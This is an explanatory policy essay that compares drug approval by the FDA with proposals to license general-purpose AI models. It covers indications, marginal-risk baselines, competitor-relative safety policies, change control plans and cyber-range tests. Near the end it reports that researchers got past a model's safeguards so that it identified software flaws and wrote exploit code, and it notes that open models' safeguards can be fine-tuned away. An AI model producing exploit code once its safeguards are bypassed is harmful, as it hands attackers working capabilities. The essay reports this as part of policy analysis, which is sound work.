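# Where the comparison with drug approval breaks down for general-purpose AI

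## What drug approval decides, and the proposal to apply it to AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Officials, scholars and campaigners have proposed that a public body should decide in much the same way whether a company may release a powerful AI model, an idea usually called "an FDA for AI". The proposals mostly concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task and have no single stated use. Whether the comparison helps depends on what a drug approval decides, which is narrower than the phrase "proven safe" suggests.

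### The approval standard

Under federal law the FDA may approve a new drug only if it finds the drug safe and effective under the conditions of use in the labelling, the official instructions to doctors on who should take the drug, for what, at what dose and with what warnings. A drug's indication is the condition and patient population for which the agency approves it. Effectiveness requires substantial evidence that the drug has the effect its maker claims. Every drug can harm someone, so showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to the FDA's guidance for companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023).

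That judgement concerns the intended population as a whole. If the FDA expects a drug to do more harm than good across that population and cannot identify the patients who would benefit, it will refuse the drug, even if some patients would gladly take it. If it can identify them, it may approve the drug for that smaller group alone, so a drug refused for one use can still be approved for another.

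Most of the evidence comes from trials in people. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper by Stein and Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes the usual sequence. Phase 1 tests for a safe dose in fewer than 100 participants. Phase 2 tests efficacy and side effects in up to several hundred people with the disease, for as long as two years. Phase 3 takes up to 3,000 volunteers and runs for one to four years. The agency reviews the trial plan before the company starts, and the results afterwards.

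### One drug through the framework

FDA reviewers record their reasoning in the benefit-risk framework, a structured table that is written in words and does not produce a score. One column holds the evidence and its uncertainties, and the other holds the reviewers' conclusions and reasons. For an invented blood pressure tablet, with invented figures, the table might read as follows.

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
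|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke and heart attack. The company wants to treat adults whose pressure stays high although they take two other drugs. | The condition is serious over the years, even though most of these patients feel well today. |
| Current treatment options | Doctors can choose among many approved drugs, but these patients have already tried several without success. | This group needs something new. Newly diagnosed patients would need it less. |
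| Benefit | Over 12 weeks, systolic pressure (the upper reading) fell by 9 mmHg more on the tablet than on a placebo, with a confidence interval of 7 to 11. The trial was too short to count strokes. | The effect is real and large enough to matter, because lower pressure predicts fewer strokes. |
| Risk and risk management | Blood potassium rose too high in 4% of patients on the tablet and 1% on the placebo. The trial excluded pregnant women. | A blood test detects the problem early. A warning, a lower dose for patients at special risk and a later study of pregnancies keep the risk acceptable. |

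Under these four rows the reviewers write an overall conclusion, in this case that the benefits outweigh the risks for adults with uncontrolled blood pressure who already take other drugs. The FDA describes this weighing as a qualitative and subjective judgement. It welcomes additional calculations in hard cases, but they only inform the decision.

The placebo is the trial's comparator, which is what researchers measure the product against. Blood pressure varies on its own, so a fall of 9 mmHg would mean little without a similar group of patients who did not get the drug. In other trials the comparator is an approved treatment. The FDA recommends this where it may be critical to know that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The endpoint is the outcome, fixed before the trial, that researchers use to judge benefit or harm. In this trial it is the change in systolic pressure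 at 12 weeks.

Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, an easier or earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. The FDA lists it among its common surrogates and notes that such markers do not measure clinical benefit directly. It accepts a surrogate as full evidence of benefit once extensive trials have shown that the marker predicts the real outcome. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate.

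Baxdrostat, a real drug, closely resembles the invented tablet. In May 2026 the agency approved it as an add-on for adults whose other medicines do not control their blood pressure, after a trial that compared it with placebo at 12 weeks, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2026). The larger dose lowered systolic pressure by 9.8 mmHg more than placebo and the smaller dose by 8.7, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Approves Baxdrostat for Uncontrolled Hypertension in First-in-Class Entry* (2026). Patients at higher risk of excess potassium or low sodium get the smaller dose.

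How much risk the FDA will tolerate depends on the top two rows of the table, the condition and the alternative treatments. Suppose the tablet caused liver failure in one patient in a thousand. The FDA would probably refuse it for a mild condition with many gentler treatments, but might well approve it for a fatal disease with no treatment.

Assessment continues after approval. Post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a product's effects after its release, can reveal harms that were too rare or too slow to appear in trials. When the FDA approved another blood-pressure drug, Tryvio, it judged that spontaneous reports of side effects would not be enough to identify harm to unborn children. It therefore required a worldwide study of women exposed to the drug during pregnancy or breastfeeding. New evidence can lead the agency to add a warning, require another study or, rarely,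 take a drug off the market.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the general form of this arrangement approval regulation. Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test its product before the firm may take some further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the test data to decide whether to permit that step. Testing alone is not enough. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI does not qualify, because it required some developers to report test results to the government but did not make permission to release a model depend on them. A simple barrier to entry, such as a licence that a firm can obtain without any experiment, does not qualify either.

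The two powers strengthen each other. The regulator needs particular results to decide, so it has both a reason and the leverage to prescribe how firms run their tests. It also usually sets a stricter standard for release than a firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more and keeps closer to the prescribed methods. Drug companies have a long-term reason to keep the regulator's trust as well. They earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company expects to apply again. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments and little from the agency's decision.

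The FDA loses much of this leverage once a product is on sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from a US research group that studies the AI industry, describes a significant drop in the agency's ability to act after a product enters the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. A company that skips a required trial before approval cannot sell its drug, but once the drug is on sale the company has less reason to pay for more studies.

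### The case for borrowing the model

Calls to extend this kind of approval to AI multiplied in 2023. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing in May that a safety review like the FDA's should precede widespread deployment, and 43 submissions to a government consultation on AI accountability named the FDA as an inspiration. Stein and Dunlop found that such calls often lacked detail. They tried to fill in that detail through a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, but drew their lessons mainly from Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk device category, and less from drugs.

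Their case rests heavily on the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and nobody else has to prove that the product is dangerous. US regulators of AI, by contrast, have tended to step in after harm has occurred, according to the AI Now Institute, often because a journalist, whistleblower or outside researcher has raised the alarm, and often too late to put things right. Stein and Dunlop recommend an approval gate before a general-purpose model reaches the market, because that is the most obvious point at which risks can spread. In high-risk areas, they would add another gate for the applications that companies build on the model.

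Market access is also a stronger incentive than a fine, which a rich technology company can budget for. It rewards companies for producing good evidence, including evidence of benefits, which AI policy has mostly neglected. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA examines efficacy as well as safety, whereas the debate on AI has focused on harm and mostly assumed the benefits. Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its flaws, does not measure benefits. A regulator needs those measurements to conclude that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

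AI Now adopts a claim from *Dangerous Times*, legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's article on the FDA's role in producing information, that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, AI models are opaque partly because regulation is weak, and waiting for better tests before requiring any would be a mistake. Carpenter and Ezell's history supports only part of this. The FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental method that happened largely outside the agency, and cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape its idea of phased trials. A regulator can advance a science of testing and make its methods standard. It is less clear that a regulator can start one from nothing, and approval decisions based on tests nobody trusts would be hard to defend.

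Writers sympathetic to the FDA model disagree about how much of it to borrow. AI Now finds the FDA most instructive as a set of lessons, "not as a road map", and takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks the approach carries over best to particular applications, where a regulator can ask whether the product works for its purpose. For general-purpose models, it thinks listing possible harms in advance may be intractable, and suggests that financial regulation, with its attention to systemic risk, may be a better guide. Stein and Dunlop still want to require approval for the general-purpose models themselves. They concede that the FDA judges products in narrow contexts and that its methods may miss systemic risks and unexpected capabilities, and they warn that the cost of compliance could favour large companies.

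### The American episode of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and restricted access to trusted partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which future models of this kind would go through a process and be released only after they had been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the technology industry and other parts of the White House opposed the idea. President Trump pulled a draft order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it.

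The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review. The National Security Agency determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of cyber capability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners; the draft had allowed up to 90. The order also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. According to CSIS, the draft had also proposed only voluntary sharing, so the licensing idea had been dropped before the delay. The order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

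Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, this is not approval regulation, because it is testing without a veto. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order nevertheless built the hard part of a binding regime. Whether a model can exploit a given software flaw is a fairly objective question, and a regulator could set a threshold on the answer. That seems right for cyber capability. But even a mandatory version would differ from drug approval, because it would measure one hazard and leave the other rows of the framework empty.

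### Five premises

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. These include an identifiable product, known firms, tests that a regulator can observe, and methods that measure risk. They do not treat poor fit with AI as proof of impossibility, since policy or changes in the industry could bring the conditions about. Taken together with the benefit-risk framework, their analysis points to five premises that the comparison needs:

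1. The product has a stated use. Reviewers of the blood-pressure tablet could ask whether it helped a particular group of adults with a particular problem. Without an indication they would have had no population over which to weigh benefits against risks.
2. There is an alternative to compare it with. The 9 mmHg was a difference from placebo, and the medicines that patients already had helped to determine how much risk was tolerable.
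3. The product tested is the product used. The tablet at the pharmacy contains the same molecule at the same dose as the tablet in the trial, so the result carries over.
4. The regulator can reverse its approval. The FDA can accept some uncertainty at the outset partly because it can later change the label or stop sales.
5. Researchers can measure the important benefits and harms. Changes in blood pressure and potassium show up within weeks, in the people who took the tablet, and the trial can count them.

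## No defined use and no standard comparison

Reviewers of the blood-pressure tablet could fill in the framework's first two rows, on the condition and the current treatments, before they saw any trial results. Reviewers of a general-purpose model could not, because the model isn't intended for a specific condition, its intended population is anyone who can get access to it, and the alternatives are whatever people do today for each of its many tasks, such as writing contracts, poems and software. The model therefore has no equivalent of medicine's standard of care, the accepted treatment for a condition.

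The rows can be filled in once someone picks a use, as the table below shows for four uses of one model. The concerns come from Wang, Selbst and colleagues' *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026), and the other entries are illustrative.

| Use | Who needs it | Alternative | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing children's stories | Parents and teachers | Published books | Unsuitable material, authors' rights |
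| Drafting legal documents | People who need a contract or a court filing | A lawyer or a standard form | False statements, leaks of client information |
| Writing software | Programmers | Writing the code by hand | Security flaws, poor code |
| Screening job applicants | Employers with many applications | A human recruiter | Discrimination |

Each use could be judged separately, but approving the model would require combining those judgements. This is difficult because the same risk can be acceptable for one use and not for another. Errors in bedtime stories are harmless, but the same error rate in insulin doses could kill people.

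Suppose, using invented figures, that an average writing session brings one unit of benefit and an average session in which a patient relies on the model for a drug dose does 50 units of harm. If 1% of sessions concern doses and the rest are for writing, the model has a net benefit of 0.49 units per session (0.99 minus 0.50), but at 3% it has a net harm of 0.53 units (1.50 minus 0.97). Benefit and harm are equal at about 2%, although the model is identical in every case. A regulator would need to know the mix of uses before release, when most users have not yet started using the model.

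A drug company claims a particular effect, and the FDA tests that claim. Makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*. The lack of a defined use also affects ordinary safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk management standards start from a product's intended use. It adds that developers of the most capable models must also consider foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

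### The legal critique

Wang and colleagues compare general-purpose models with task-specific AI, which developers build for one job, such as scoring loan applications. They identify four differences that matter to regulators.

A general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its uses share no purpose. They share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and a regulator can learn little about harm from either. Rules for the model as a whole end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

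General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. Someone testing a loan-scoring system can compare its predictions with actual repayments, restrict the test to the kind of applicants the system will score, and expect another tester to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task like this to test, so testers measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that bear little resemblance to the work people give the model.

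The remaining differences concern who should judge the product and who should be held responsible for it. Copyright, defamation, fraud and weapons each have their own laws and experts. Several companies may also adapt a model before it reaches a user, so the original developer cannot foresee many of its uses, and a court cannot easily separate that developer's part in a harm from everyone else's. But drug regulation also involves several specialisms and long supply chains. The lack of a shared purpose and the weakness of general tests undermine the comparison more, because they leave regulators with nothing definite to approve.

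Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, reach a similar view of licensing, which they define as permission for an activity that the law otherwise forbids. Premarket standards work best when they capture how people use a technology. Crash tests, for example, are informative because they imitate real accidents. But the developer of what researchers call a "taskless" model may not know its full range of uses when the model is finished. Guha and colleagues do not rule out licensing for all AI. The FDA had authorised 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, but those systems have a narrow scope, and they doubt that the agency's premarket approach and timelines would suit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

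They also object on practical grounds that a licensing agency would need scarce expertise, that developers abroad could evade it, and that its costs could entrench large companies. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. They would rather begin with reports of harmful incidents and independent audits, and they advise against a single new AI regulator because at least eight agencies already have some authority over AI. Incident reports would give the government better evidence of how people use models, which an approval decision lacks. But the reports would not stop a release, and they would come too late to prevent an irreversible harm.

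Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, on three conditions: rules about uses are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. The risk of a model helping someone make biological weapons might meet these conditions. A regulator can assess whether a model gives novices dangerous help without knowing how everyone else uses it, so the lack of a defined use matters less. But that assessment would determine only whether the hazard is tolerable, and could not establish that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

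### Off-label use

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that AI models are not "pills designed and tested for a specific use". A defender of the comparison can reply that people also use pills for more than one specific use. Doctors in the United States often prescribe approved drugs off-label, meaning for a purpose or population outside the approved labelling. Propranolol, an old blood-pressure drug, is a familiar remedy for stage fright. The FDA did not approve it for that use, but this does not make the original approval pointless. Perhaps a regulator could likewise approve a model for a few core uses and tolerate the rest.

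The approved use contributes more than this reply suggests. Before the violinist takes a tablet, studies in other patients have established workable doses, common side effects and who should avoid the drug, and much of that knowledge still applies. A licensed doctor, who can ask about the patient's history and whom the patient can sue, then decides whether the unapproved use makes sense. The company generally may not promote the drug for that use.

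A general-purpose model has no tested use to serve as a baseline for its other uses. Testing how well it writes stories, for instance, reveals little about whether it gives correct drug doses. Most people also use it without going through a professional. The contrast with drugs is weaker in some settings. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a model is licensed and remains answerable for the result, and a provider could test a handful of named uses and forbid others in its terms of service. Even so, almost every use of a general-purpose model would be off-label, whereas off-label use of a drug is an exception to its approved indications.

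### Approving applications

A stronger reply is to approve the applications that companies build on models instead of the models themselves. An application has a stated use, so the framework's rows can be filled in again. The FDA has sketched how this might work in medicine. In August 2026 its medical devices centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on products that use AI to generate text, images or other content. The paper sets no policy. The centre asked for comments and received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

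The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to the discussion paper quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Eglovitch reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) that the agency would evaluate the final product that the user sees, as configured for real use, and not only the foundation model, which is the general-purpose model underneath it. Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the evaluation would be based on the product's intended use and proportionate to its risk.

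Risk would depend on how independently the product acts and how serious a wrong output would be. In examples from the paper reported by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both products only give information. Once the use is defined, the product can also be compared with a standard. Where a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice.

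Even when a device has a stated use, it can be hard to keep the device within it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a conversation may begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. The FDA would therefore test whether a device stays within its scope when users push against it, and would also count excessive refusal as a failure. Lenz identifies a more basic gap, which is that the paper does not explain how developers should set acceptance criteria for a product whose outputs vary so much. She thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing methods.

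For the underlying model, the FDA proposes a voluntary master file. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in healthcare. Companies building devices on the model could refer to the file in their own applications. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and each company would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

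This arrangement is sensible for medical devices, but it leaves much ungoverned. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not specify which AI functions count as devices, and the law firm WSGR says it does not address the broader use of AI in clinical care. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain may therefore get advice that no regulator has assessed, while a company selling a dedicated app for the same purpose would need to submit evidence. Consumer tools are already spreading. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, though Innolitics points to one narrow, clinician-supervised product, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

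Outside medicine, many applications, such as homework helpers, can be sold without approval. Approval also does not stop people from using a model to help with an attack, because they do not submit a product for review. A flaw in one foundation model may recur in hundreds of applications, but a regulator has little power over the model itself if its developer can decline to submit a file on it.

Stein and Dunlop propose one gate for models and another for high-risk applications, which would cover more of this. The gate for models would still have no defined use to assess, as a drug's indication provides, so it could decide little beyond a few severe hazards. For those, a regulator would have to specify how much added danger is too much and what baseline to measure it against.

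### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues' *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, describes the measure as sensible in general, partly because the total risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. Guha and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without it. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and received suggestions about how someone might cause a pandemic. The exercise attracted wide press coverage and fed into proposals to restrict language models, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Their comparison does not cover the far more capable models that came later, but it shows that an alarming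 answer is not by itself evidence of added risk.

To estimate how much risk a model adds, researchers need to know the risk without it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers break a scenario such as a cyberattack into parameters, estimate each one for a world without language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimate the change when attackers have a model's help. This procedure fits less well where the danger is that people lose control of an AI system, because that cannot happen without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a threshold should use absolute increases in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

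Researchers then have to decide whether the starting level includes other AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a world without modern AI systems to one that contains the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. The choice can decide the outcome, as in the following invented example, in which novices attempt a dangerous task first unaided and then with each of four successive models.

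| | Novices who succeed | Rise over the previous model | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | | |
| Model 1 | 8% | 3 points (over no AI) | 3 points |
| Model 2 | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Model 3 | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Model 4 | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |

Suppose a regulator refuses any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 4 percentage points. Every model passes if it is compared with its predecessor, but only Model 1 passes if the comparison is with unaided novices. By comparing each model with its predecessor, the regulator could approve all of them without breaking its rule, even though 170 in every 1,000 attempts succeed with Model 4, up from 50 before AI. A rule based on relative increases would make the trend look reassuring, because the increase shrinks from 60% for the first model to 38%, 27% and 21% for the next three.

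The argument for counting existing models is that doing so measures what the decision can change. If Model 3 remains available, refusing Model 4 prevents 30 successes per 1,000 attempts, not 120, and deprives everyone else of the new model's benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities people can already get cheaply. The no-AI baseline can also produce perverse results, because a cautious newcomer whose model gave novices a 10% success rate would fail the test while Model 4 stayed on sale at 17%.

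The case for the no-AI baseline is that it measures the total risk added by successive models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. In the example, risk grows only linearly because each model adds the same amount, but it would grow exponentially if each model were allowed to add a fixed percentage. Neither rule limits the total. Drug trials have a version of this problem. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, a series of trials can end with a drug that barely beats placebo, which statisticians call biocreep. The usual precaution is to base the permitted loss on the older drug's known advantage over placebo, so that placebo remains part of the calculation.

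A regulator should assess benefits against whatever baseline it chooses for risks. The trial of the blood-pressure tablet compared both the fall in pressure and the rise in potassium with the same placebo. If a developer compares its model's dangers with those of a rival's product, but its usefulness with having no AI, the model will look good on almost any data.

### When a competitor sets the standard

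Some companies' safety policies use existing models as a baseline for judging risk. Williams and colleagues found that, of the 13 organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company using this baseline might weaken its safeguards after a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

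The policies set different conditions for taking competitors into account. Under Anthropic's, the company might lower its safeguards in such a case, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's required rigorous confirmation of what the competitor had done, a public acknowledgement and no meaningful increase in overall risk. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than the competitor. Under Meta's, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model, which made the test harder to fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's policy a lower score on risk tolerance because it allowed comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

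The companies' reasoning has some merit, because expensive safeguards do little good if an attacker can switch to another model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using two models together. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. The reasoning also fails for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. A company can also rarely verify a competitor's capabilities and safeguards well enough to know that the comparison is sound.

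When the FDA accepts an approved drug as a comparator, it has already judged that drug's benefits and risks, whereas a competitor's AI model may have passed no outside review. The least careful developer can therefore set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* extends the worry to comparisons with models that competitors have not yet released, since each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

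A single company cannot control its competitors, so the existing-model baseline describes its own influence fairly accurately. A regulator that can veto every release, however, allowed the earlier models onto the market itself. It has good reason to set its limit against the no-AI baseline and to use existing models only to estimate what a refusal would achieve. That estimate depends on whether the regulator can still withdraw the earlier models. If it can withdraw Model 3, it need not start from the 14% success rate when judging Model 4.

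## Models that keep changing and copies that cannot be recalled

Evidence about a drug accumulates because every study and doctor's report concerns the same molecule, and the FDA can stop sales if that evidence turns bad. The provider of a hosted general-purpose model, which runs on computers the provider controls, can change the model overnight but can also switch it off. A developer that publishes open weights, meaning the model's parameters in files that anyone can copy, run and modify, can do little afterward to control changes or recall copies.

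### What counts as the same model

Drug regulation has an identifiable unit, the molecule, which the law helps to define through categories such as the "new molecular entity". Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI has an equivalent. Developers retrain their models, and other companies fine-tune them (train them further on new data) or add scaffolding, software that gives a model tools or lets it work through long tasks by itself. Any of these changes can alter the model's risks, and many happen after the developer has finished testing. A regulator would have to decide which changes produce a new model that needs its own approval, and whether a separately trained model with nearly the same design and data counts as new.

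Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. If regulators approved the underlying model, one approval would cover two products with very different risks. If they approved the model together with its safeguards, every adjustment to a safeguard would create a new product.

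The choice of unit also determines which data a regulator can pool. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients with a molecule or a hip implant because both the product and the experiences are similar enough. Suppose 3,000 people use a product and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. A common statistical rule is to divide three by the number of people, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If those people were split evenly among ten versions, and nobody knows whether the versions share the same risks, there are data from only 300 people for each version, enough to rule out only rates above about 1 in 100.

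A popular hosted model can partly make up for this with volume, because it may handle more conversations in a day than a drug trial has participants. The extra data helps the provider detect harms that are visible in its records, but it helps much less with harms that appear elsewhere months later, when the provider may already have replaced the version responsible.

### Approving changes in advance

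Drugs also change a little. For example, a manufacturer may move production to another factory. The FDA sorts such changes by how much they could affect the drug. The manufacturer needs approval before it makes a major change but can list a minor one in its annual report.

The FDA has a more flexible arrangement for medical devices that contain AI, called the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan together with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

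For example, the plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might let the company retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, but require it to test every new version on the same 2,000 scans and release only versions that miss no more strokes than the approved one did. The FDA would then have approved a procedure with limits, and the company could keep improving the software within them.

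A similar plan could work for parts of a general-purpose model. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially dangerous requests. A regulator could give advance approval for retraining a classifier, provided that the retraining doesn't increase the number of dangerous requests let through and only slightly increases the number of harmless requests blocked. The company could then repair a weakness within days. If every change needed approval, a known flaw would remain while the regulator considered the repair.

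But such a plan covers only changes that the company foresaw and knows how to test. Stroke-detection software retrained on more scans still detects strokes, whereas retraining a general-purpose model can give it abilities that nobody planned, and there is no intended use against which to judge whether a change has gone too far. The plan also binds only the company that submitted it. Another company that fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools may change the risks just as much, and Carpenter and Ezell note that such companies may lack the expertise and confidential information to test as rigorously as the original developer.

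Legislators could instead require a fresh assessment after any large change. An early version of Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have made developers publish a transparency report on each "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that people can fine-tune away an open model's safeguards with minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened safeguards through small changes, and standard tests often missed the effects.

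A regulator could therefore base the decision to require a full review on risk itself. The developer would run a short set of tests for severe hazards after every change, and a result above a fixed limit would trigger the review. This would catch some unforeseen changes, but only while the tests remained demanding enough to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

### How quickly a test ages

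The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended range for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest range. It ran those tests with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results therefore measure the models' capabilities more than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

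The results came from different models, so they do not show that any one model became more dangerous between April and December. But the test lost much of its value. A regulator that had used success on the small network to identify exceptional models would have needed a new criterion within eight months. It would have needed another soon afterwards, because the hardest range can no longer separate the strongest models either. By contrast, the FDA has judged blood-pressure drugs by the same measurement for decades.

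Approvals would also go out of date. A regulator might pass a model in April because it cannot complete an attack alone, and in the autumn someone might give it better tools or pair it with a stronger model. Approvals could expire after a set period, and the developer would then have to test the model again. Running the tests need not cost much, since the institute put the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at $168. Building a harder range each time the models catch up is more demanding. Expiry dates are also useful only if the regulator can withdraw a model that fails.

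### Switching off a hosted model

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison, a software developer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute, and the first message failed at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Other users may have lost access earlier or later, but no drug recall could remove all the doses already in people's homes in one evening.

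The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could do the same, so the marginal risk was small. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

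The drug Tysabri went through a similar sequence, but it was off the market for about 15 months, compared with 19 days for Fable 5. The FDA approved it for multiple sclerosis in November 2004. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, after patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. In March 2006 a panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence at a public meeting. In June the FDA allowed the drug back on the condition that only registered doctors prescribed it, only registered centres gave it, and every patient enrolled in a monitoring programme.

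Part of that difference comes from the evidence, because doctors had to find and confirm cases of a rare disease, while Anthropic could immediately try a reported technique on its own model. Part also comes from the procedure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that in the case of Fable 5 "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release" or what would make such models safe enough. It objects that the government offered only verbal evidence, that Anthropic had to negotiate the model's return in private, and that the directive came without published reasons or a proper way to appeal. Cato opposes an FDA for AI but concedes that the FDA's established process is more predictable.

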